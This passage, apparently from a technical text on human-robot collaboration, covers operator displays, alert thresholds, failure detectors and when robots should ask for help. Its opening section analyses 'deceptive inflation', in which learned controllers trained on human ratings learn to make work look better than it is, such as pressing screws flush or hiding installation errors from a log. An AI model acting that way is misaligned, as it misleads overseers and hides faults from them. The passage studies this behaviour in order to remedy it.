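Suppose the way of doing the task that gets the best ratings really differs from the best way. The highly rated way then has a higher average G_obs but a lower average G, so its average G_obs − G must be larger, and so must E⁺ − E⁻. Evaluators must therefore overestimate it more than they do the best way, underestimate it less, or both.

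Lang and colleagues call the first result "deceptive inflation", in which the controller gets better ratings by making its work look better than it is. They call the second "overjustification", in which the controller gives up some real value to show evaluators that its work is good. "Deceptive" here means that training has systematically favoured behaviour that gives people false beliefs. It does not imply that the controller intends anything.

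The proof assumes that the same event always looks the same to the evaluator and that the software has unlimited comparisons to learn from. It also assumes that evaluators choose the attempt they expect to be better, with some random error. Lang and colleagues consider this last assumption optimistic because real people are less consistent.

#### Deceptive inflation and overjustification in a factory

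Suppose the screwdriving arm has a learned controller and people rate its work from photographs. A tight screw is worth 10 points and anything else is worth nothing. At one awkward hole, the arm can tighten the screw carefully, which works 70% of the time and otherwise leaves the screw visibly sticking out. It can also press the screw flush without engaging the thread, which always looks right but never holds.

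The evaluators believe that 90% of flush screws are tight, so they value each one at 9 points. Careful tightening has a true value of 7 and an apparent value of 0.7 × 9 = 6.3. Pressing has a true value of 0 and an apparent value of 9, so training on these ratings would teach the arm to press. Pressing would still appear better if the evaluators were more suspicious. If they thought only half of flush screws were tight, its apparent value would be 5, compared with 3.5 for careful tightening. The evaluators need a torque reading, because tight and loose flush screws look the same in a photograph.

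Overjustification would occur if the arm tightened its screws properly but learned to tug at each one in front of the camera, because evaluators give better ratings when they can see that a screw holds. If tugging adds 5 seconds to the 30 the arm needs for each part, output falls from 120 parts an hour to 103. The tugging might be worth the time if it were the only test, but if the arm already records torque, the factory loses 17 parts an hour for no benefit.

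In one of Lang and colleagues' own examples, a software agent installs programs while a person reads its log, and the agent can hide the error messages from a failed installation. If the person tends to assume that an empty log means the agent left the system alone, the agent learns to hide errors. If she is suspicious enough of an empty log, the agent stops hiding them. Suspicion works here because a successful installation leaves a message in the log, whereas in the screw example honest and dishonest work look identical.

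#### Possible remedies

The training software could take the evaluators' limited view into account. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary training had failed to find the best behaviour, and the adjusted training found it in three. They attributed one of these successes to luck, because the ratings did not contain enough information to identify the best behaviour. In all four cases, the software had an exact model of the simulated evaluator's beliefs. Real evaluators' beliefs vary, and nobody can specify them completely.

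Even perfect knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs may not be enough. If two outcomes always look the same to her, her ratings can show only the average value she places on them, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for what remains unknown. They mention the option of combining many cheap ratings from partial views with a few expensive ones from full views. For the screwdriving arm, a full view could mean a torque test on some randomly chosen parts.

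Training on an operator's corrections would have the same weakness if the software treated uncorrected work as approved. An operator who notices 20% of the arm's faults would correct about one of the six bad parts made in an hour. The other five would enter the training data as examples of good work.

Training a robot arm on photographs can also make the operator's trust less accurate. Suppose that of the 120 parts an arm assembles each hour, three have a visible fault, such as a missing screw, and three have a loose screw that looks tight. After training, the arm no longer makes visible mistakes, but two of the three parts that used to have them now have loose screws instead. The true failure rate has fallen slightly, from 5% to 4.2%. The operator, who judges by appearance, sees a fall from 2.5% to zero and has no visible reason to keep checking.

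## Displays that show what a robot is doing and will do next

A torque reading on a small screen at the bench would show the operator which screws are loose when she can't tell by looking. A display is useful when it helps her distinguish states she would otherwise confuse, so an engineer choosing a display should first work out which states those are.

For most robots, the operator needs to know what the robot is doing, why, what it will do next and how likely that is to work. Suppose a palletising arm stands still with a carton in its gripper. The display could show its current action ("holding carton 14"), the reason ("waiting for pallet sensor") and its next action ("will place on left when sensor clears"). It could also show "grip confidence 80%", but this helps only if about 80 of every 100 grips with that label hold.

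*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, sorts similar information into three levels. The "agent" can be a robot or planning software. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it works under, and level 3 covers the expected outcome, including the chance of failure.

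The levels follow Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection, except that a display can skip one. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely result. If a mobile robot is coming up behind her, she needs to know that it will pass on her left, but she doesn't immediately need the reason for its route. Chen, Procci and colleagues also expect workload to rise as a display shows more, because the operator has more to read. Software can offset some of this added workload by doing the arithmetic for her. For example, "Screws run out in 12 minutes" is easier to use than a stock count and a rate of use.

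*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) starts from the ways people and robots depend on each other, and sets out three requirements for both partners. Observability means making the relevant parts of one's status and knowledge visible to the other. Predictability means acting regularly enough that the other can plan around it. Directability means that each can influence the other's behaviour through commands, suggestions or warnings. A screen that shows the arm is about to set a carton down crookedly is of little use if the operator can't pause the arm.

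The method of Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues is to list each task in a job, how reliably the main performer can do it, and whether a partner could help. The screwdriving arm is not perfectly reliable at tightening screws, and the operator could improve the result by testing doubtful ones. She therefore needs to know which screws are doubtful and be able to hold a part back before it moves on. She can do little to help the mobile robot drive across the hall, so she does not need to follow its whole route. Johnson and colleagues advise designers to aim for sufficient information, not the maximum, because too much can be as big a problem as too little.

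### Lights and sounds

A coloured lamp is cheap, visible across a hall and quick to read, but it can show only a few states. One colour therefore often has to cover several reasons why the robot is standing still. Flashing patterns add states, but the operator has to remember what each pattern means.

Workers may not understand a robot's lights even when they work like a car's turn signals. In *But Where Are You Going?!*, Fraune and Knepper report a test in which 16 Amazon workers walked three loops around an area with a robot built to move carts. The robot signalled turns with strips of lights at its top, its bottom or both, or didn't use lights to signal them at all. Some workers understood the lights at once, and one called them the main indicator of what the robot would do. Others didn't realise that the lights were meant to work like a car's, and one asked for brake lights and "a real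 turn signal". These findings come from interviews, so they can't show whether the lights prevented collisions. In separate focus groups, 24 workers asked for simple signals when a robot is close and its intentions are unclear, which suggests that a light should stay off the rest of the time.

Sound can reach an operator whose eyes are on her work, but machinery can drown it out, and she can't tell from a single tone which robot made it. A spoken message is more specific but harder to take in while she is reading an instruction or talking to a colleague. Vitrano, Micheli and Leva (2025) report that in industrial work with robots, language tasks made workload worse and touch feedback improved it. A wristband that vibrates as a robot approaches would work in noise and wouldn't give her more to read or listen to, if she is willing to wear it all day.

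When a robot sends the same message through two channels, such as sound and light, the operator can also still receive it if one channel fails. *From caged robots to high-fives in robotics* (Sanfilippo, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) makes this case for noisy and complex workplaces. The benefit is lost if one robot uses a buzzer and another uses a lamp, because the operator then has two signals to learn and no backup for either.

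### Movement that reveals a goal

A robot can also communicate through the way it moves. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish predictable movement, which is what a person expects when she already knows the robot's goal, from legible movement, which lets her work out the goal before the robot reaches it. Their experiments confirmed that the two can conflict.

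Their models build on the idea that people expect a robot to move efficiently. A simple version, with figures chosen for illustration, shows where the conflict comes from. An arm reaches for one of two trays, both 100 centimetres ahead, one 20 centimetres to the left of centre and the other 20 centimetres to the right. At any point on the way, let d_R be the detour the arm has made if it is going to the right tray, meaning the extra distance compared with a straight line, and let d_L be the same for the left tray. If the observer finds longer detours less likely, her estimate might be

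P(right) = e^(−d_R/10) / (e^(−d_R/10) + e^(−d_L/10))

with distances in centimetres. Suppose the arm goes straight to the right tray. Halfway there, d_R is 0 and d_L is 7.3, so she puts the chance of "right" at 68%. If the arm instead swings out until it is 25 centimetres right of centre at the halfway point, d_R is 4.2 and d_L is 21.2, and her estimate rises to 85%. The curved path is less efficient and less like what she would have predicted, but it gives the goal away sooner for only 4 extra centimetres.

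Exaggerating a movement helps real observers only up to a point, although by this formula swinging out 60 centimetres would be better still, at 95%. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how far a movement could depart from what people expect and tested the results on novices. Legibility rose significantly within the limit, but beyond it the movement became confusing and people's confidence in their guess fell significantly. The formula doesn't capture this because it allows for only two trays, while a person who sees an exaggerated swing may conclude that the arm is going somewhere else or has broken down.

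Legible movement needs no screen, but the operator has to watch it from a good angle. Someone standing to the side of the arm would see it move forward but might not notice whether it was 10 or 25 centimetres off centre. Legible movement also gives no information while the arm is still, when hidden state is most dangerous. Fraune and Knepper point out that a safety system that detects a problem usually triggers an emergency stop, which overrides any planned movement.

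People also draw conclusions that a robot's movement doesn't support. One of the Amazon workers saw the robot stop abruptly for no apparent reason and concluded that it had good brakes and could probably stop for a person, but the worker had no information about whether the robot could detect people.

### Projected paths and augmented reality

A projector on a mobile robot can draw the robot's path on the floor, where everyone nearby can see it. If the robot travels at 1.3 metres per second and the drawing extends 3 metres ahead, people get 2.3 seconds of notice. If an operator has her back to the robot, the light may reach the floor beside her bench before the robot does. A projector above the bench could mark the next screw hole on a workpiece.

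Projection needs a clear surface. Sunlight can wash out the image, and the operator's hands can block it. Projection also works poorly for an arm that moves through the air, because an outline on the floor shows the area beneath the arm but not how high the arm is.

An augmented-reality headset can draw a robot arm's upcoming path in the air or mark a robot on the other side of a wall. Its main limitation is the size of the picture. A display that covers an angle of 40 degrees is only 73 centimetres wide at a distance of 1 metre, so an operator looking at her workpiece could miss the graphics for a robot approaching from behind. An arrow at the edge of the display or a sound from the robot's direction can tell her to turn round, but that cue then provides the warning, and she may not need the headset.

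Nagahara, Techasarntikul and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Visual, Auditory, and Mixed Interfaces on Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested cues of this kind with different numbers of robots, comparing visual augmented reality, sound, and the two together. They measured collisions, the closest distance to a robot, response time and task completion time. The combined cues reduced the average number of collisions by roughly 19% to 49% compared with single cues. This result compares displays with each other, so it doesn't show how much any of them improves on having no display.

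The advantage shrank as the number of robots grew. Nagahara and colleagues suggest that people had too little room to avoid several robots at once. If so, a better display would not have helped much, and a factory should instead widen the aisles or stop sending robots through together. The result is fairly encouraging for the bench operator, who has only one mobile robot to avoid.

Adding detail to a headset display may help less than adding sound. Techasarntikul, Owaki and Shimonishi (2023) gave people augmented-reality glasses with different levels of information and found no significant difference in task performance (*Effectiveness of environment-aware AR interfaces on task performance in a workspace setting*). This result gives a factory no reason to pay for the extra information, though it doesn't prove that the information was useless.

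### Camera views and live models

Unlike a sensor, a camera can reveal faults that nobody thought to look for, such as a torn carton or a puddle of oil. But interpreting the picture takes the operator's attention, and with several cameras she also has to work out how the pictures fit together.

Ramos, Sagar and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of Control and Perception Interface Factors*, tested camera displays for a task drawn from catheter manufacturing. Workers cut away the catheter's covering material with a razor blade, which is physically demanding and gives uneven results, so a remotely controlled robot might do it better. Participants steered a robot arm that cut styrofoam with a hot wire. They had one attempt per piece and could not correct a bad cut. On their screen, they could view images from three cameras and a live 3D model of the robot.

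Thirteen people compared two ways of steering. In one, the directions of the hand control stayed fixed whichever camera view they selected, so a push to the right might not move the wire to the right on the screen. In the other, the directions matched the selected view. Matching raised the quality of the cut by about one point on a ten-point scale (p = 0.039, effect size r = 0.65), and participants also thought they had done better with it (r = 0.73). An r of 0 means that neither design did better overall, and an r of 1 means that every difference favoured the same one.

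Another 13 people compared two ways of arranging the camera views. One design showed a single view at a time, and people switched views by clicking on a camera in the 3D model. The other showed all the views together. Frustration was 1.4 points lower on a ten-point scale with the views together (r = 0.74), but performance did not differ significantly. Judging these screens only by how much operators liked them would suggest an improvement in both experiments, but only the matched controls measurably improved the work.

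Both results need repeating. With 13 people, the tests could reliably detect only very large effects, and Ramos and colleagues did not correct for the number of measures they tested, so some of the significant differences may be due to chance. The steering result also matters less to operators who only watch, though they would benefit from it when they have to move a jammed arm by remote control.

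The 3D model did poorly. Participants seldom looked at it, and they still ran into things because they lost track of the tool. Ramos and colleagues recommend using sound or touch to help people avoid collisions, since participants had to keep watching the fine line they were cutting. A live model may be more useful for an overview of a whole production line, where it can show a robot from any side with nothing blocking the view.

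But a live model contains only sensor data and assumptions built into its software. If no sensor measures the cartons on a pallet, the model may show a straight stack while the real one leans. At the plant where Wanda Holbrook died, a model fed by the same fixture sensors would have shown an empty fixture. Someone standing next to the fixture could have noticed that it was not empty, but a supervisor in a control room would have seen a normal picture. Designers can reduce this risk by drawing measured objects as solid and assumed ones as outlines.

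### Performance and reported trust

Displays can improve people's performance, their trust in the robot, or both. Chen, Barnes and colleagues summarise a series of simulations with two military systems designed around the three levels of transparency. Across the studies, people performed better with more transparent agents and rated them as more trustworthy.

In describing the original model, Chen, Procci and colleagues wrote that they did not expect trust to increase with transparency, because a display that reveals an unreliable system should make people trust it less. The rise in trust in the simulations is compatible with this if the agents were mostly reliable. Still, better performance and higher trust together don't show that trust is calibrated.

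Suppose planning software gives an operator 100 suggestions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. She decides well when she accepts a right suggestion or rejects a wrong one.

| Display | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions rejected | All suggestions accepted | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 85 | 75 |
| Persuasive | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 100 | 80 |
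| Informative | 76 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 82 | 90 |

With the persuasive display, she accepts every suggestion, so her reliance rises and her performance improves, but she no longer catches any mistakes. With the informative display, she accepts slightly fewer suggestions than before and performs much better. An experiment that reported only average performance and trust would make the persuasive display look like a success. Researchers should therefore report separately how people respond when the robot is right and when it is wrong.

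The table also rests on the assumption that rejecting a wrong suggestion solves the problem. Chen, Procci and colleagues include a case in which the operator correctly distrusts the system but replaces its mistake with one of her own. A display that explains the system's reasoning might help her more than one that shows only the system's confidence.

### Clutter, overconfidence and changed plans

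Three robots with four pieces of information each give the operator 12 items to read. At one second per item, a full check once a minute would take a fifth of her time. The usual solution is to show only exceptions and keep the rest a click away. Bahodi and colleagues found that people monitoring several robots were more likely to look at a warning when the screen showed it explicitly. But an empty screen can mean either that all is well or that the connection has failed. A small clock that runs only while data arrives would let her distinguish the two.

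A display that presents its results as certain can also make people careless. Software might use the torque readings to mark 12 of the screwdriving arm's 120 parts each hour as doubtful, including four of the six bad ones. If the operator tests those 12 properly, she finds four bad parts, whereas 12 parts chosen at random would contain 0.6 on average. But two of the other 108 parts are also bad, and a green tick next to each of the 108 would give her false confidence.

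The display could instead state that about one unmarked part in 50 is faulty. She should also still test an unmarked part occasionally, since a wrong torque setting could leave every screw loose without any part being marked. The risk doesn't justify hiding the readings, because she would then have even less information.

Learned controllers are harder to display because the robot may not do what the display shows. For example, the arm that picks mixed parts from a bin recalculates its picks as the pile shifts. If it keeps to each displayed choice 90% of the time, and the changes are independent, it will follow a displayed sequence of four picks only 66% of the time. An operator who sees the display be wrong every few minutes will probably stop looking at it, while one who hasn't yet seen it fail may rely on it and put her hand where the arm is about to go.

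Engineers can shorten the forecast to the next pick and make the controller commit to it before the arm moves. If the controller has to change the pick, the arm pauses for a second while the display updates. With one change in ten picks, this adds an average of 0.1 seconds per pick. Engineers can also display a zone instead of a path and have a separate safety function stop the arm if it leaves the zone. The display's reliability then no longer depends on predicting the controller. A large zone gives the operator less information about where the arm will go, and a small one causes more stops.

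A robot's reasons are harder to display than its movements. Software can generate a plausible reason for a learned controller's choice even when something else determined it. To avoid misleading operators, a display may therefore have to omit the reason and show the next action and the measured success rate instead.

### Displays for the three robots

The screwdriving arm needs a torque display at the edge of the bench, where the operator can see it without turning her head. The display marks doubtful parts and shows the product name and torque setting so that she can compare them with the work order. The display also needs a button that holds a part back. Testing the 12 doubtful parts each hour takes her 4 minutes if each test takes 20 seconds.

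Because she works within reach of this arm, she also has to know whether it can move. A dark power lamp, as in the first section, leaves some doubt. A better lamp would have its own power supply and show white for "off" and amber for "waiting, may move", so a dark lamp would mean only that the lamp was broken. She would still have to isolate the power before putting her hands inside, because a lamp can show the wrong colour.

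A short sound is the best choice for the mobile robot because the robot approaches her from behind. If the sound starts when the robot is 5 metres away and travelling at 1.3 metres per second, she has almost 4 seconds to pull in her chair. At four deliveries an hour, she would hear it 32 times in a shift, which seems tolerable. A path projected on the floor would back up the sound when the hall is loud. The light could change colour once the scanner detects her, since whether the robot has sensed her is the hidden state she can least observe for herself. Workers in Fraune and Knepper's studies also wanted robots to indicate when they had sensed people. The automatic stop has to work whether or not she sees the light. A headset would not be worthwhile here, since she would have to wear it for eight hours to be warned of 32 arrivals.

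The operator can see the palletising arm only on a screen, so the display needs a second camera view from behind the stack and a status line that gives the reason for any stop and the arm's next action. A sensor that measures the tilt of the stack would be more useful than a live 3D model, which would draw the cartons straight without such a sensor, even if they were leaning. Looking at the two camera pictures for 3 seconds every minute takes 5% of her time. With the torque tests included, routine checks take just under 12% of her shift, not counting time spent on faults. Each picture should include a running clock generated by the camera, so that she can tell whether the arm is at rest or the image has frozen.

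## Alerts and requests for help

A display helps the operator only when she looks at it. An alert makes her look, and a request for help also asks her to do something, such as free a jammed carton. Both interrupt her assembly work, so an engineer has to decide how likely a fault must be before the robot calls her.

### The alert threshold

Let *p* be the probability of a fault, C_f the cost of a needless call and C_m the extra cost of finding a fault late because nobody called. A call is needless with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C_f. Staying silent has an expected cost of pC_m. Calling is cheaper when

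(1 − p)C_f < pC_m, or p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

Suppose a needless screw test takes the operator 20 seconds, and a loose screw that reaches the next station adds 180 seconds of work. Testing a part is then worthwhile if its chance of being faulty is more than 20/(20 + 180), or 10%. The screwdriving arm gets 5% of its parts wrong, so testing every part would take more time than it saves.

If the next station glues a cover over the screws and a repair takes 30 minutes, the threshold falls to 1.1%. The operator should then test everything by that rule, but 120 tests an hour would take 40 minutes and leave little time for assembly or the other two robots. The formula covers one call at a time, but each extra interruption disrupts her work more when she has already had many. A threshold this low is a reason to automate the test or improve the arm.

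The formula suits faults whose consequences people can compare, but it is a poor way to decide when to protect someone from a moving arm. A safety function should handle that protection.

### Why a better robot can have less believable alarms

Suppose the screwdriving arm has a better detector than the torque display described earlier, one that catches 90% of bad parts and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. The table shows an average hour with the arm as it is and after an improvement that cuts its fault rate to 1%.

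| | 5% of parts faulty | 1% of parts faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Bad parts | 6 | 1.2 |
| True alerts | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| False alerts | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 49% | 15% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. False alerts come from good parts, and the improved arm makes about as many of those as the original, but true alerts have almost disappeared. The chance that five alerts in a row are all false rises from 4% with the original arm to 43% with the improved one, so the operator will often see such a run and may conclude that the detector has broken.

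The factory can fix some of this by adjusting the detector. Suppose a stricter setting catches only 70% of bad parts but flags just 1% of good ones. With the improved arm, this setting produces two alerts an hour, 41% of them true. If each needless test takes 20 seconds and each missed fault takes 180, errors take up 89 seconds an hour with the strict setting and 140 with the original one. With the old arm, the strict setting would have been worse, at 347 seconds against 222. Engineers should therefore readjust a detector whenever the robot's fault rate changes, even when the rate falls.

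Bahodi and colleagues cite several studies in which false alarms reduced people's trust in a system. An operator who doubts an alert may still spend 20 seconds checking it. But if she starts to ignore half of the alerts, she will respond to only 45% of faults, even with a detector that catches 90% of them.

One accident investigation gives some support to this concern. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, report that US investigators of the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery noted that false alarms were common. The investigators also found that procedures were outdated and that operators did not follow them correctly, so it is unclear how much the false alarms contributed to the accident.

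### An experiment with and without warnings

Bahodi and colleagues tested how warnings affect people who monitor several robots at once. Participants followed three or six simulated robots on a map. Every five seconds, one robot veered off its planned path. After six seconds off the path, it either corrected itself or stopped, unless the participant had already steered it back. In half of the rounds, an orange icon in a list beside the map marked any robot that had strayed, while in the rest participants had to spot it on the map.

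A robot earned 10 points a second while it was on its path, 5 while it was off it and none once it had stopped. Each of the 22 participants, mostly students, completed all four combinations of robots and warnings, spending 2.5 minutes on each. The researchers left out one person who chose to watch without helping any robot.

| Average effect of warnings | Three robots | Six robots |
|---|---|---|
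| Reaction to a straying robot | 1.0 second faster (p = 0.020) | 2.1 seconds faster (p < 0.001) |
| Complete stops per round | No significant difference | 1.5 fewer (p = 0.016) |
| Points per round | No significant difference | 172 more (p < 0.001) |

Robots strayed at the same rate in every round, so people with six robots had more places to look but no more faults to fix. This suggests that warnings help mainly by reducing how much people have to search. The bench operator can't see all three of her robots at once, so she probably gains more from warnings than someone who can see three robots on one map.

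Participants rated the automation as more capable when there were six robots. The software was the same, but each robot strayed less often because the faults were spread across more robots. People were also slowest to react with six robots and no warnings. Because they were too busy to intervene, they saw robots correct themselves in cases where they would otherwise have stepped in first. The median share of recoveries that were automatic was 18% in this condition and zero in the other three.

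The warnings also changed where people looked. More than half of the participants said in interviews that when the icons were on, they used the map mainly to steer robots back. Bahodi and colleagues worry that people lose their overview this way, and recommend designs that reward watching the whole scene. Five participants suggested putting the warnings on the map itself, so that they would see each warning together with the robot's surroundings.

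Ignoring the map did little harm in the experiment because every straying robot triggered a warning. The screwdriving arm's detector, by contrast, misses about five bad parts per shift. The experiment therefore shows the value of nearly perfect warnings over a few minutes, but not what happens after weeks with a detector that is wrong half the time.

### When to sound the alert

The threshold determines how likely a fault must be before the software alerts the operator, but the engineer also has to choose how long the software waits for more evidence. As a fault develops, the software's estimate usually becomes more certain, but the operator has less time to intervene.

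The leaning stack on the pallet falls 60 seconds after the tilt becomes visible. If a sound takes 2 seconds to get the operator's attention, and she and the arm then need 21 seconds to prevent the fall, the alert must come within the first 37 seconds. This example assumes that 20% of stacks that have leaned for 5 seconds go on to fall, compared with 80% of those still leaning after 30 seconds and 95% after 50.

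An alert at 5 seconds would give the operator plenty of time, but four times out of five the stack would settle without her help. An alert at 50 seconds would almost always be needed but would always come too late. At 30 seconds, it would usually be needed and would leave her 7 seconds to spare. A small mark on the screen at 5 seconds would inform her early without interrupting her, and a sound at 30 seconds would then alert her.

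An early alert can look false even when it is correct. If an operator is warned that a stack of cartons may fall and straightens it, she never learns whether it would have fallen. An experiment by Gupta and colleagues, summarised by Bahodi and colleagues, found a similar problem in driving. People who received a higher rate of early skid warnings had less confidence in the system than people who received late ones. The suggested reason is that early warnings made the system seem unable to recognise real danger. A driver who feels no skid has nothing to check the warning against, and neither does an operator whose stack still looks straight. Showing the measured tilt with the alert would at least give the operator the evidence for it.

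Bahodi and colleagues also describe work by Breslow and colleagues, who adapted the fan-out model to predict when a supervisor was about to miss a threat to a drone, and alerted her on that basis. Breslow and colleagues stressed that an alert is less useful if it appears too late. The trust results from driving are therefore a reason to explain early alerts rather than to wait until a fault is obvious.

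### How learned controllers detect their own failures

A torque limit can detect a loose screw because engineers know how one shows up in the data, but a learned controller can fail in ways nobody anticipated. Recent research tries to detect such failures from the controller's own calculations, mostly for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Many of these controllers plan a short series of movements, carry out the first few, take a new picture and plan again.

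The 2025 method *SAFE* adds a small network that computes a failure score from the controller's internal values before each action. Researchers train this network on successful and failed attempts. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, point out a weakness in this training, which labels every moment of a failed attempt as a failure, including the beginning, when the robot was still working normally.

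To correct this, Ma and colleagues first train their detector on signs that need no human labels, such as the robot freezing, making unusually large movements or producing successive plans that conflict. A person then marks the moment of failure in the small share of attempts for which the detector's predictions are least certain.

They tested the method in simulation with three controllers, on seven tasks that were not in the detector's training data. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen failing moment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, which would be 50% for guessing. The results for the better version of each method are as follows.

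| Controller | FailureSpot | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 90.5% | 76.6% |
| π0-FAST | 85.8% | 81.9% |
| OpenVLA | 66.5% | 67.7% |

On the same scale, the hypothetical screw detector would score 92.5%. The best result is close to that, but neither method works well with OpenVLA. The human labels also matter a great deal. With π0, one version of the detector that learned from movement patterns alone scored only 31% on new tasks, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because π0 often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, so its movements look steady and its plans agree with each other even when it is failing.

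*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two checks that need no failed attempts. The first compares the controller's successive plans where they overlap in time. If one plan puts the gripper at the left edge of the bin at a given moment and the next puts it at the right edge at that same moment, something may be wrong. A single change of plan is normal, so the software averages the disagreement over time. The second check compares the numbers in the controller's last layer with those it produced on its training examples. A large distance between them suggests a situation unlike anything in the training data. The robot raises an alarm if either measure passes its limit.

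One advantage of this method is that Seligmann and colleagues tested it on real robots, using six tasks, two controllers and roughly 80 attempts for each combination. They combined precision (the share of alarms that are true) and recall (the share of failures caught) into a score that reaches 1 if the detector can catch every failure without a false alarm. The scores ranged from 0.86 to 1.00 with the controller X-VLA and from 0.63 to 0.96 with π0.5. The checks added at most 3 milliseconds to each round of planning, so they are not too slow to use.

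#### How much warning they give

None of these results includes a typical lead time in seconds, which an operator would need to know. Seligmann and colleagues measured how far into an attempt the alarm came, on a scale where 0 is the start and 1 means it came only at the end or not at all. Averaged over different settings, their scores were between 0.08 and 0.49. Even when an alarm comes a quarter of the way through an attempt, the robot may already have dropped the part. They did not mark a moment of failure because their robots could retry, which makes any such moment arbitrary.

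Ma and colleagues did mark it, and at the most accurate setting their alarms came before the average marked moment. This is encouraging, but an average can include false alarms during normal work as well as useful early warnings.

Whether an alarm counts as early also depends on the time it is compared with. *SAFE* (2025) reports alarms raised before the time when a human annotator thought someone should take over. For unclear failures, the annotators set that time a few seconds after the robot got stuck, or after it had retried a grasp several times, so an alarm could count as early even though the robot was already stuck.

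The controllers in the simulation by Ma and colleagues failed in 19% to 46% of attempts. A production robot would have to fail far less often, so a smaller share of alarms would be true, as the calculation for the screwdriving arm shows. A plant would need to measure false alarms during ordinary production before connecting such a detector to a buzzer.

Some failures also produce no unusual signal. Seligmann and colleagues cite a robot that confidently ignores its instruction or stops, and warn against relying on the detector alone for safety around people. For the bin-picking arm, a separate check that a part has arrived in the tray would catch both failures.

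### When a robot should ask for help

A robot that can estimate its chance of failure can ask for help before it attempts a task. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024), participants supervised a simulated robot that took objects from grocery shelves. They could interrupt the robot and collect the object themselves with a joystick, and they had to collect it when the robot asked for help. The team earned 3 points when the robot succeeded alone, 1 when it asked for help and 0 when the participant interrupted, and lost 4 when the robot failed.

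If the robot asks for help needlessly, the team scores 1 point instead of 3, a loss of 2. If it fails without asking, the team scores −4 instead of 1, a loss of 5. The alert threshold is therefore 2/(2 + 5), or 29%, and the robot should ask when its chance of failure is higher than that. It failed 3% of the time when the path to the object was clear and 25% of the time when something was in the way, so by this rule it should never ask.

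But the person can also interrupt. When an object is obstructed, an uninterrupted attempt earns an average of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points. If people interrupt more than 20% of such attempts, the average falls below the 1 point for asking for help. From the behaviour of 33 people, Mangalindan and colleagues estimated that those with high trust interrupted 6% of these attempts and those with low trust 57%. The robot should therefore ask for help with obstructed objects only when trust is low.

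The robot can't observe trust, so the software estimates it from earlier events. Under the policy that Mangalindan and colleagues calculated, the robot asks for help with an obstructed object unless the probability of high trust is above about 0.73. At that probability, the expected rate of interruptions is 20%. The points at stake in the current attempt therefore explain almost all of the policy, and any later benefit from building trust adds little.

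#### Whether asking raises trust

Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that asking for help with a difficult object can repair trust, perhaps because the robot seems careful. They estimate a 13% chance that a request changes low trust to high, but the standard error is 17 percentage points, so the true effect could well be zero. *On Trust-aware Assistance-seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2023) had estimated 44% from only nine people. In the larger study, success with a difficult object changed low trust to high 64% of the time, much more often than a request did.

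In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024) asked 11 people to rate their trust in the robot on an 11-point scale after every attempt. The average was 7.4 after a success, 7.0 after a request for help, 6.6 after a failure and 6.2 after the person interrupted. In their model, 92% of the previous trust value carries over each time, and a request for help with a difficult object adds 0.52 points. Trust of 5 therefore rises to 5.12, while trust of 7 falls to 6.96. These figures suggest that asking for help lowers trust much less than failing does, and may raise it a little when it is low. They don't support asking for help as a way to increase the trust of an operator who already trusts the robot.

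#### Tests of the policy

In a second experiment, 18 people worked with a robot that followed the trust-aware policy and with one that never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other (p = 0.0007), and people also reported more trust in the trust-aware robot. This is good evidence for asking sometimes over never asking, but weaker evidence for tracking trust, because Mangalindan and colleagues did not include a robot that asked about every obstructed object. By their own estimates, never asking was worth 1.02 points per obstructed object and always asking was worth 1, so there was little reason to choose one over the other as the comparison. The 2023 study compared the policy with always asking about difficult objects, and the trust-aware robot did better, but only five people took part.

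The policy's drawback for a factory is that the robot stops asking for help when trust is high, which is also when the operator is least likely to check it. Obstructed objects are no easier than before, and a quarter of the attempts still fail. In this task, the points compensate for the failures. If a failure means a crushed carton or a damaged fixture, the robot should decide whether to ask based on its chance of failure, however much the operator trusts it.

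Mangalindan and Srivastava came closer to the bench operator's situation by giving people a second task, keeping a cursor inside a moving ball. Participants interrupted the robot in 9.5% of cases, compared with 17.3% in the earlier study without a second task. They may have trusted the robot more, or they may just have been busy. Under the new policy, the robot asks for help with difficult objects when trust is low, and also when the person seems to be neglecting the ball to watch the robot. The robot stands still after asking, so the operator can finish her own task before taking over. The median score was 65.75 with this policy and 57 with a robot that never asked, but only five people tested the policy, which is too little evidence to rely on.

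### What a request should contain

An operator who hears a buzzer from the palletising cell has to find out what happened before she can decide whether to go. A good request saves her that step. If a carton is stuck in the gripper, the message could contain four things:

- a picture of the gripper, which may show something the software has not recognised, such as a torn carton
- the attempts so far ("released twice, carton did not drop"), so that she doesn't repeat them
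- the chance that another attempt will work ("30%"), based on how often it has worked before
- the time left ("conveyor full in 4 minutes"), so that she can finish the product in her hands if there is time

One participant in Bahodi and colleagues' warning experiment asked for a figure like the 30% to decide which straying robots to leave alone. The other items on the list follow from what the operator has to decide. The experiments on warnings and requests varied whether a message appeared, not what it contained, so they don't show how much each item helps.

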